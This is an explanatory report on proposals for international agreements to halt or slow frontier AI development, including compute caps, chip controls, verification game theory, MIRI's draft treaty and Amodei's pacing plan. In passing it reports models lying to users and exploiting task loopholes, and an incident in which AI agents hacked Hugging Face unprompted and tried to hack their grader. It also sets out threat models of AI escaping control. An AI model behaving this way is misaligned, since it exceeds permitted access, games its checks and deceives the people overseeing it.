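# A global agreement to restrict AI development: its prospects, and the limits set by free-speech and privacy law

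## What a global limit on AI would cover

A global agreement to restrict AI development would be a treaty, or a group of linked treaties, in which states promise to stop, cap or slow the building of the most capable AI systems and to hold companies on their territory to the same limits. No such treaty is in force, though several drafts and outlines exist. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) identifies three components of such agreements: rules that define the parties' commitments, an institution that settles disputes and penalises violations, and technical means of checking and enforcing the rules.

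Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Many of the proposals target a more distant prospect, superintelligence, which is AI that surpasses humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is hard to write into a treaty because nobody has built it and nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would prefer to limit what models can do, but their draft halt agreement with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, instead limits the inputs used to build them, because inspectors can measure those.

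### How developers make a frontier model

Current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and a frontier model has hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights. An algorithm sets these weights during a training run, rather than programmers choosing them by hand. The computer feeds the model examples in batches, and after each batch the algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors.

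The scarcest input to AI development is the AI chip, a specialised processor that does the necessary arithmetic quickly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, the first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips. Few companies can supply them. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all of the advanced ones, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory the chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines. China has a small supply chain of its own. A government that wants to regulate chips can therefore start with a handful of factories, then track the chips through sales to data centres.

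Developers also need data, which they gather from across the internet and then filter and clean, often with a great deal of human labour. A state could hamper training by restricting access to data. Proposals for a global limit mostly don't cover data, probably because it is easy to copy.

Algorithms include the design of the network, the rule for adjusting its weights, and the method for dividing the work among thousands of chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three every year as algorithms improve. The transformer, the network design that most leading models now use, cut that requirement about sevenfold. Algorithms exist in papers, code and people's memories, so a state that wants to control them has to control research.

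A training run uses chips, data and algorithms to produce a model. Its size is the total number of arithmetic steps it performs, called floating-point operations, or FLOP. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that the largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) in 2025, according to a summary on the legal blog Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A state could require a permit before a run starts, or send inspectors while it is under way. It would have to monitor more than the first stage, called pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training, in which developers refine the model with further examples and rewards, and from extra computing at the time of use.

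Training produces a file of weights. Whoever holds this file can run and modify the model without repeating the training. Some developers keep the file and give customers access to the model through their own servers. Others publish it for anyone to download, and after that a government can do very little to restrict the model.

### Five kinds of limit

A compute cap is a legal limit on the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that a developer may use to train one model. Scher and colleagues propose a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, which is a hundred times the proposed cap. The Chinese company DeepSeek had already exceeded the cap with its V3 model, which used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

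Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. On the same assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in about three hours.

A cap restricts conduct, so the owner of a large data centre could quickly break it. Controls on chips limit the capacity to break it. States would record who owns chips and where they are, restrict their manufacture and sale, or require owners to keep any sizeable cluster in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. How well inspectors could count the chips is a separate problem. Such controls can support a cap or stand alone, as export controls on AI chips already do.

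Neither measure addresses improvements in training methods. If the threefold yearly improvement continued, then in a little over four years a run of 10^22 FLOP, a week's work for those sixteen chips, could match what takes 10^24 FLOP today. Scher and colleagues therefore add a ban on some research, though they concede that such bans are "normally a bad idea". They would restrict research on methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, techniques for training across scattered sites that monitors would miss, and the design of better AI chips. Where they ban research outright, they would also ban teaching and publishing it. Work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis would remain unrestricted.

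Control over the release of weights is a narrower measure. A laboratory could still build a model, but it could not publish the weights and would have to keep them secure. The controls must be in place before the weights are released. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with openly released weights. They see no feasible way to stop people from using those models and would restrict only large-scale further training.

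The last kind of limit slows the frontier and requires checks between steps, but sets no final ceiling. The leading example is a proposal for American law that a treaty could copy. In an essay of 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that Anthropic had delayed its next training run. The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that he presented the essay as "Part Two" of a September call for a slowdown. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he wants Congress to require a risk assessment before each new training run, another before the developer uses the model internally, and another before release, which a regulator could forbid.

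Amodei also wants to slow recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build their own successors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, reports that Anthropic now keeps any new frontier model out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work, and that Amodei asks for a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Within hours, OpenAI's leaders published a different idea, which was to set flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence may become. This too would limit capability, so whoever drafts it will need a way to measure capability.

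### From a treaty to a private laboratory

Most frontier laboratories are private companies, and companies do not sign treaties. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) that national governments can peacefully stop a race between companies, but that stopping a race between countries takes "unprecedented international coordination". A treaty on AI has to do both, so states must agree to limits with one another and then impose them on their own companies.

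Under Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, each state would promise not to conduct prohibited training and "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct it. A state needs domestic law to keep the second part of that promise. Scher and colleagues point to two American precedents. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed an implementation act in 1998, and the Department of Commerce wrote regulations that companies had to follow. After the country ratified the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to ban the chemicals the protocol covered.

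Countries would implement an AI treaty in the same way. A legislature would write the cap or the research ban into a statute, and a regulator would issue permits, inspect data centres and take violators to court. In court, the company or one of its researchers could argue that the statute violates their rights. The judge would test it against the country's constitution and whatever human rights law applies there. If the statute were struck down, the state would still be bound by the treaty but unable to carry it out at home.

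Different limits affect different rights. Moving privately owned chips into central facilities raises questions of property, and Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government might have to use its power to take property for public purposes, with compensation. Inspections and ownership registers raise questions of privacy. A ban on publishing research or releasing model weights raises questions of free speech, and a cap on training might too, though less obviously.

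### Why the parties would have to check on one another

Even if every state passed the right laws, each would still be unsure whether the others were enforcing theirs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. The paper argues against relying on goodwill because some states may see an advantage in cheating.

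A small example shows how much depends on detection. Two states, A and B, have agreed to restrain their AI projects. The illustrative numbers below measure only how much each state likes each outcome, with A's number first in each cell.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

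Now suppose B looks for cheating, and let p be the chance that B detects it in time to start racing too. The cheating side gets 4 if it escapes detection and 1 if it is caught, because both sides then race. On average cheating is worth 4(1 − p) + p, which is 4 − 3p. Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so cheating is the worse choice once p is above one third. Cheating is worth 3.4 if the chance of detection is 20 percent, and 2.5 if it is 50 percent.

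The one-third threshold depends on the payoffs chosen. In general, p must exceed the extra gain from successful cheating (here 4 − 3) divided by the gap between racing alone and racing together (here 4 − 1). If the payoff for racing alone were 10 instead of 4, the threshold would rise to seven ninths, or about 78 percent. Late detection does not count towards p. A state that achieves breakout, meaning that it leaves or breaks the agreement and gains a decisive advantage before others can respond, has in effect escaped detection, even if inspectors uncover the full violation a month later.

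The problem becomes a different kind of problem if racing alone is itself disastrous, for example because the racing state may lose control of what it builds. The lone racer's payoff then falls from 4 to 2, and the other payoffs stay the same.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does best by matching B, holding back if B holds back (a payoff of 3 rather than 2) and racing if B races (1 rather than 0). Neither state is tempted to cheat a partner it trusts, but either might race out of fear that the other already has, so the task is to assure each that the other is holding back. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this a trust dilemma and argue that a race to superintelligence has this form, because war, loss of control over the AI or the collapse of democratic checks at home could ruin the winner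 too.

Let q be A's confidence that B is restraining. Restraint is then worth 3q to A, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so A should restrain when q is above one half. Katzke and Futerman's table rates mutual restraint at 10, racing alone at 2 and a mutual race at 1, which lowers the required confidence to one ninth, or about 11 percent. Their claim that verification could be far from perfect and still work rests on this arithmetic, so it depends on how accurate the 10 is.

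In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 preprint, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues model the shift from one game to the other. They assume that a state that races runs a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and they allow the loss to exceed anything the state could win. On the example's scale, racing alone is worth 4 if all goes well, but only 2 on average if the government scores a catastrophe at about −9. Two governments with the same evidence could score a catastrophe differently and so believe they are in different games. The model also yields a case that a symmetrical table cannot show, in which the leading state prefers to pause but the one behind sees a chance to overtake and races. Whether the United States and China face either game is disputed.

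Inspection carries a risk in both cases. An inspector who sees enough to confirm that a data centre is within the rules may also see things its owner needs to keep secret. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that treats this trade-off as the main obstacle to arms control in general. Katzke and Futerman expect it to be milder for superintelligence, because such a project would need the very largest data centres and would stand apart from most civilian AI. That separation looks doubtful when commercial companies are training the frontier models. Katzke and Futerman also acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread a training run over many sites or use far less compute.

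## The case for an international halt

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is also the fullest statement of the case for stopping. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley published it in November 2025, and a conference version appeared in July 2026. Earlier in 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, had argued in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. Scher and colleagues need only a weaker claim, because they hold that a 10 percent chance of extinction is reason enough to stop.

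### The argument

Their argument, which other supporters of a prohibition largely share, runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies are trying to build superintelligence and may succeed within years.
2. Nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under human control, and nobody is on course to find out in time.
3. A superintelligence outside human control could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and there would be no second attempt.
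4. The danger is the same whoever builds it, so a halt in one country leaves it in place.
5. The benefits on offer do not justify a risk of this size.
6. Governments can find and stop the work today, but may lose that ability if they wait.

If all six premises hold, governments should agree to stop the work everywhere, and soon. Opponents get off at different points.

Supporters of a halt cite AI companies' own announcements in answer to people who see nothing to ban because they expect current methods to stall far short of superintelligence. In a June 2026 essay for the magazine Persuasion, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, quotes Sam Altman's description of OpenAI as "a superintelligence research company". Scher and colleagues add forecasts by independent experts, whose median dates for AI that can automate AI research fall between 2028 and 2033.

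The claim about control rests on how developers make models. An algorithm sets the weights, so no engineer can write a goal into them, and nobody can read them well enough to know how the model will act in unfamiliar situations. Miotti cites Dario Amodei's estimate that researchers understand perhaps 3 percent of what happens inside a model. Scher and colleagues point to current models that lie to users and exploit loopholes in tasks despite their developers' best efforts. These failures show that present training does not reliably produce obedient models, but someone may still find a better method in time. Scher and colleagues admit that they offer only intuitions on this point, not a full defence.

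OpenAI and Anthropic both set up teams that hoped to automate alignment research, the study of how to make models pursue the goals people intend. OpenAI has since disbanded its team. Scher and colleagues argue that a model clever enough to solve alignment may already be too dangerous to build, while a weaker one may not solve it quickly. They also reject government licensing of superintelligence, because a regulator who doesn't know how to control such systems can't tell which ones deserve a licence.

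Other opponents accept that AI is dangerous but expect society to adapt by building defences early, as it has with most dangerous technologies. Scher and colleagues grant that humanity could probably survive mass unemployment, cyberattacks or even AI-designed biological weapons. They think an AI system that takes power from humans is different because nobody would be left to correct the mistake. The system might act deliberately to stop people from building a rival, or it might pursue some other goal without regard for human survival. Defences could also come too late, for example if AI hackers can attack power grids before engineers are able to secure them all.

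The sharpest disagreement is over whether it matters who builds superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They contrast their plan with a strategy that Amodei and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed in 2024, to race ahead while slowing opponents down. That strategy makes sense only if the winner can control the superintelligence it builds, so much of the disagreement is about control. The United States and China face the trust dilemma if the winner can't control it, and something closer to the prisoner's dilemma otherwise.

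The 10 percent figure comes from expert opinion. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task, so most gave a lower number. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, and Yoshua Bengio, the most cited living scientist, has said 20 percent. A lower estimate does not by itself defeat the argument, since a 1 percent chance of eight billion deaths still amounts to 80 million expected deaths. It matters more when the benefits of AI are counted, because a halt that lasts decades could delay medical treatments, and people would die waiting for them. Scher and colleagues judge the risk of racing to be greater, but they do not try to estimate the lives at stake on each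 side.

A government might accept all this and still prefer to wait until models show dangerous abilities. OpenAI's leaders lean this way. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* says they would raise the limits on intelligence gradually, as safety techniques improve. Scher and colleagues object that nobody can reliably predict when training will produce a dangerous ability. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which requires more intrusive checks. Miotti adds that better chips and algorithms could, within a few years, make the necessary equipment too small to monitor. He is confident that states can monitor it now, because the chip supply chain is narrow and large data centres are visible on satellite images. Critics of verification dispute that, and if they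 are right, the case for a treaty fails.

### How the 2025 draft would work

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so Scher and colleagues presume that any AI development breaking the training limits without authorisation is an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer says it is for.

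The United States and China would lead the coalition. At first they would be the only members of its Executive Council, which acts by consensus, so either could block a decision. A technical body under a Director-General would do the daily work and could change the thresholds in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Scher and colleagues keep the council small because these two countries dominate AI and because a small group can revise the rules quickly. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* carries a related draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which has the same thresholds but a more conventional structure. Its council has 15 seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and decides most questions by majority. The United States or China could lose a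 vote there, which probably makes that version harder for them to accept.

Any training run above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site. The developer would have to submit its code, give supervised access to its data, and use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities during training. Above 10^24 FLOP, the draft would allow training only by special exception, for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety testing. Developers could not add more than 10^23 FLOP of further training to existing models. Without this limit, a developer could greatly improve a strong existing model while staying under the main ceiling.

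The ceiling is low by industry standards. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twenty times the ceiling. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account of the draft, cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025. However, at a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms, the computing needed for a given capability falls twentyfold in about 2.7 years, so a developer could have matched GPT-4 without breaking the ceiling by the end of 2025. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and they prefer a low number because a ceiling set too high could be disastrous.

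The draft would also require states to gather chips into monitored sites. The rule covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which MIRI compares to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Three ordinary servers with eight H100s each would fall under it if they were in the same building. The sister draft gives states 120 days to find and move these clusters, and suggests that inspectors should be able to reach each site from an international airport within 12 hours. Owners could keep smaller sets of chips anywhere, as long as they did not link them into a larger cluster. Some other proposals would monitor only newly made chips, since these will soon outnumber the old ones. Scher and colleagues think this reasoning is mistaken, because the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips exist, however small their share of the total.

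### Countries that refuse to join

In separate work on countries that stay outside an agreement, the MIRI Technical Governance Team admits that partial membership could make things worse, because cautious countries would slow down while reckless ones raced ahead. Researchers might also move abroad, and since few people can advance frontier AI, even a handful could make a difference.

The proposal deals with countries that stay outside the agreement mainly by denying them hardware. Members would refuse to sell outsiders AI chips or chip-making machines, and the chips outsiders already own would gradually wear out or become obsolete. Members would also ban imports of outsiders' AI services and forbid their own citizens to fund, teach or assist banned research anywhere. Countries that joined would get access to supervised computing for beneficial uses, and poorer ones would get help with the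 costs. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, has a disputed status, so it could accept inspections through a side arrangement, as it does for its nuclear facilities.

If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could move from sanctions to cyberattacks and, as a last resort, to military strikes on the facilities. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and help neutralise its own chips, and it would face the same measures if it later tried to build superintelligence.

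Scher and colleagues cite North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world could deal with countries that stay outside the agreement. North Korea is an awkward example because it built nuclear weapons despite crippling sanctions. The team treats a single superintelligence built outside the agreement as comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange, so even one failure of sanctions would defeat the agreement's purpose. Military strikes on a nuclear power could start the war that the drafters hope to avoid. The plan therefore works only if the countries with large stocks of chips, whose membership the team calls vital, join voluntarily or under economic pressure.

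### Getting there in stages

MIRI's summary describes a gradual path to the full agreement, beginning with a joint American and Chinese promise not to use AI for acts such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Each country would start to track its own chips, and researchers would begin work on verification. Next, officials would open secure channels, disclose some information about their most powerful systems and notify each other before major training runs. The two governments would then negotiate limits and test the inspection methods together. They would sign a binding agreement and bring in other countries only after completing these steps.

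A gradual approach is hard to reconcile with the argument for urgency. Scher and colleagues believe the limits they propose would be enough if governments adopted them today, but they warn that better algorithms and wider ownership of chips will erode them. Both trends would continue during years of confidence-building. The sister draft acknowledges this difficulty and advises against smaller steps that leave AI development running, arguing that the situation is "already clearly out-of-hand". But Scher and colleagues also concede that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. A gradual approach may therefore be the only one available, even if it would take effect too late.

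### The costs the drafters concede

Scher and colleagues are unusually frank about the drawbacks of their plan. The world would give up useful AI capabilities, the industry and financial markets would suffer, and the United States would surrender its technological lead. Surrendering that lead is a large concession to ask of the country whose leadership matters most, and an uneven one, since China would give up a smaller lead or none.

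Inspections could leak secrets. The United States and China would have inspectors inside each other's data centres, with access to the code and data of the runs they approve. The draft bars inspectors from taking data or storage devices away, but they could still remember what they saw.

The drafters also accept that a government could abuse the machinery of a halt, which would concentrate AI chips in a few places, monitor training runs and track researchers. They propose safeguards such as narrow legal powers and transparency, then argue that the alternative is worse. If a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. If the superintelligence obeys nobody, the result may be extinction. This reply is strong for anyone who thinks superintelligence is coming, but anyone who doubts that would be accepting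 a definite expansion of state power as protection from an event that may never happen.

Some critics think the draft is too lenient because it leaves the chips intact, so a state that broke the agreement could start training quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them, which would give others time to intervene. Scher and colleagues chose the milder version because it preserves the use of existing AI and has a better chance of political support. They concede that covert projects might still succeed, and that leaders might abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves if they feared such a project.

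### The compute-cap treaty of 2023

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), which predates MIRI's draft, proposed a ban on AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulation of those above 10^21. Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, was much stricter than the later draft in one respect, because his treaty would have forbidden states and companies to possess or use systems above the ceiling as well as to develop them. GPT-4 was already on sale and well over the limit, so its users would have had to give it up. Miotti also wanted to ban human-level AI, while Scher and colleagues chiefly target AI beyond that level.

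Miotti's treaty had weaker enforcement than MIRI's draft. States would report their own large concentrations of chips and promise to negotiate over inspections and an international agency. The treaty did not ban research, and it relied on a yearly conference in Geneva that could lower the ceiling as algorithms improved. MIRI's draft adds inspectors, chip consolidation and research restrictions, but it keeps the same ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model trained at that ceiling in 2025 would be as capable as one that needed nine times as much computing in 2023. To hold capability constant, MIRI would have had to lower the ceiling to roughly 10^23 FLOP.

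### Who backs a prohibition

In the autumn of 2025 a public call for a prohibition drew support from leading AI scientists and an odd mix of American political figures. According to Miotti's essay, the political figures included Susan Rice, a former national security adviser; Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump; and Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In June 2026 a former British defence secretary added his support in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, published by RUSI, a London defence think tank.

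In Britain, ControlAI has turned the idea into a bill, which Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced on 8 September 2026. It would create criminal offences for developing superintelligence and oblige the government to seek a global ban (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). More than 70 MPs and peers then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. The government refused its support (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*), and bills of this kind rarely become law without it.

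Counts of supporters can overstate support for a ban. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* credits the group with 125 signatures from British parliamentarians in sixteen months, but the statement they signed recognises the risk of extinction and calls for binding regulation, not a ban. Some company leaders' support is conditional, and is for a pause or slowdown rather than a prohibition. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as willing to support a pause if other countries and companies also paused, and Amodei as in favour of trying to slow down on similar terms.

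The most ambitious American proposal comes from Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont. In May 2026 he urged Trump and Xi Jinping to work towards a treaty banning superintelligence. In September he announced a bill, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. He introduced the bill in the Senate on 23 September, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House version the next day.

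The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, whereas MIRI's draft would lift the halt once the danger had passed. It would also pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version applies the pause to systems trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, ten times MIRI's ceiling. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence abroad. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), they include Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI and said that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

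The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, but the Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. The next day Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who helped introduce the House bill, called for a ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI. One man replied that he had terminal lung cancer and asked her to reconsider, because AI-powered research might save his life (Tom's Hardware, *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*). Sanders plans to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Trump could still veto it. His administration sees AI as a race against China and has ruled out mandatory licensing of new models.

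## The case for slowing down while keeping a lead

Some people who fear superintelligence want to slow AI development without stopping it. They argue that safety research needs more time, that democracies should take that time while staying ahead of authoritarian states, and that an agreement with rivals comes last. Dario Amodei set out this position in two essays, in September and November 2026. Both people who want a ban and people who want no limits have criticized him.

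The slogan "pacing the frontier" is older than the essays. It was the title of an open letter that AI company employees published at the end of July 2026, and Amodei links to the letter where he names the goal of his plan. On the ChinaTalk podcast *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun counts the letter among the events that set off that summer's public argument over AI safety.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI models have begun to speed up the building of their successors. The second is an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Nobody had told the agents to attack it, and they also tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months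 a more capable swarm with the same faults could hijack computers across the internet.

He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability.

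Not everyone accepts that AI progress is accelerating out of control. In June, Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quoted sceptics who thought that Anthropic's evidence, mainly the growing share of code that AI writes, showed only that the tool was useful. Better evidence came in November, when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. This is a large effect, but it does not show that the rate will keep rising.

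### The three steps

Amodei's first step is to put outside evaluators inside every frontier company. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, and mostly the same permissions as the company's own risk assessment staff. They would check whether the company follows the safety practices it claims to follow, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The other steps depend on this one, because a company that promises to slow down must be able to show its rivals that it has.

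In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei would prefer regulation, since it also binds companies that refuse to cooperate, but he thinks laws may come too slowly and wants voluntary agreements in the meantime.

The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Amodei describes four levels of agreement. The two governments could start by banning AI assistance for biological weapons, then require tests of powerful models before release. A more ambitious deal would set a speed limit on AI-driven AI research. The last level is a full pause, which he thinks unlikely because each side would struggle to check on the other.

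Verification becomes a serious problem well before that last level. Amodei's model for the speed limit is SALT, the Cold War talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one where it is answering questions about recipes. Evaluators inside the building could tell the difference, but China would have to let them in.

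### A speed limit on self-improvement

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes slowing recursive self-improvement by keeping each new frontier model out of AI research for 60 to 90 days at first. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile Hot Air commentary that outlines the plan in detail, reports that he compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Work on safety and security would probably be exempt.

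The wait sets a minimum time between generations of models. Even if building a new model took no time, a 60-day wait would allow only about six generations a year, a 90-day wait about four, and Anthropic's 14-day wait 26. But a wait does not limit how much better each generation is, and the company could presumably keep using its previous model for research during the wait. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, thinks nothing in the plan would stop progress "from dramatically accelerating from where it is today".

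Amodei's other main proposal is to let a regulator block models. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds and the safeguards a company must have at each one. It could then forbid training or using a model that passed a threshold without the required safeguards, even if the model posed no imminent danger. He names the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, as a possible regulator.

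He prefers blocking to a compute cap, which has the weakness that better algorithms steadily erode it. They don't erode a rule about what a model can do, but somebody has to measure what the model can do, and that problem led MIRI's drafters to limit compute instead. Nathan Lambert, a guest on the ChinaTalk podcast, argues that nobody can measure the frontier. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, share MIRI's doubt that regulators could tell which models are dangerous, and they warn that companies would continue with official approval.

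### Spending the lead

In the September essay, Amodei says that any slowdown by American companies must be "limited by the lead" they hold over Chinese projects (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). If they slowed down more than that, he argues, less careful Chinese companies would run the same risks of losing control, and China might gain the means to dominate democracies militarily.

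Slowing down until China catches up gives American companies only as much extra time as their lead. Suppose they are six months ahead, about the figure MIRI's drafters use, and Chinese companies keep advancing at the Americans' old pace. If the Americans drop to half speed, China catches up in a year. The Americans make six months' progress in that year, so they gain six months. If they drop to a quarter of their old speed, China catches up in eight months. The Americans make two months' progress in that time, so they again gain six months. Amodei's extra year or two would therefore require a lead of a year or two.

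Anthropic does not claim to have a lead. Its *2028* (May 2026) put American models at least several months ahead and argued that tighter export controls could "lock in a 12-24 month lead". Estimates of the present gap vary widely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the gap is larger than Amodei does. Hot Air points to a Chinese model released on 4 November that came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index, though a single index is weak evidence about a whole industry.

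A country can therefore slow down and keep its lead only if its rival slows down too. Amodei's plan relies on export controls to slow the rival. If American companies slowed to half their old pace and a chip shortage held Chinese companies to three quarters of it, the six-month American lead would last two years, and American companies would gain a year of extra time. If both sides ran at half the old American pace, the gap would never close.

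It is uncertain whether the controls can slow China that much. Anthropic cites an analysis which found that Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as NVIDIA in 2026. Yet Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier. Anthropic attributes this to their use of loopholes in the controls and to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If that is right, stricter enforcement could widen the gap. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would also have less to copy, so the lead might shrink by less than the arithmetic suggests.

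In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never explains what the lead is in. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, factories and drones. Bauschard also points out that Amodei fears AI systems will escape human control, yet treats a Chinese AI as an obedient weapon of the Chinese state. Amodei has a partial answer, since he lists loss of control and military domination as separate dangers of a Chinese lead, but the more likely loss of control is, the less either country gains from a lead.

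### Export controls first, cooperation later

Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines out of China, stop both smuggling and the remote use of foreign data centres, and prevent unauthorised distillation. He writes that these measures, if done well, would widen America's lead significantly over three to five years, and that a wider lead would leave more room to negotiate limits later.

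Amodei estimates that a swarm that could hijack the internet may be six to twelve months away, so an agreement that waited for the lead to grow could arrive years too late. However, he says his steps need not come strictly in order, and the ban on AI-assisted bioweapons could start at once. The speed limit on self-improvement matters more but is much harder to negotiate.

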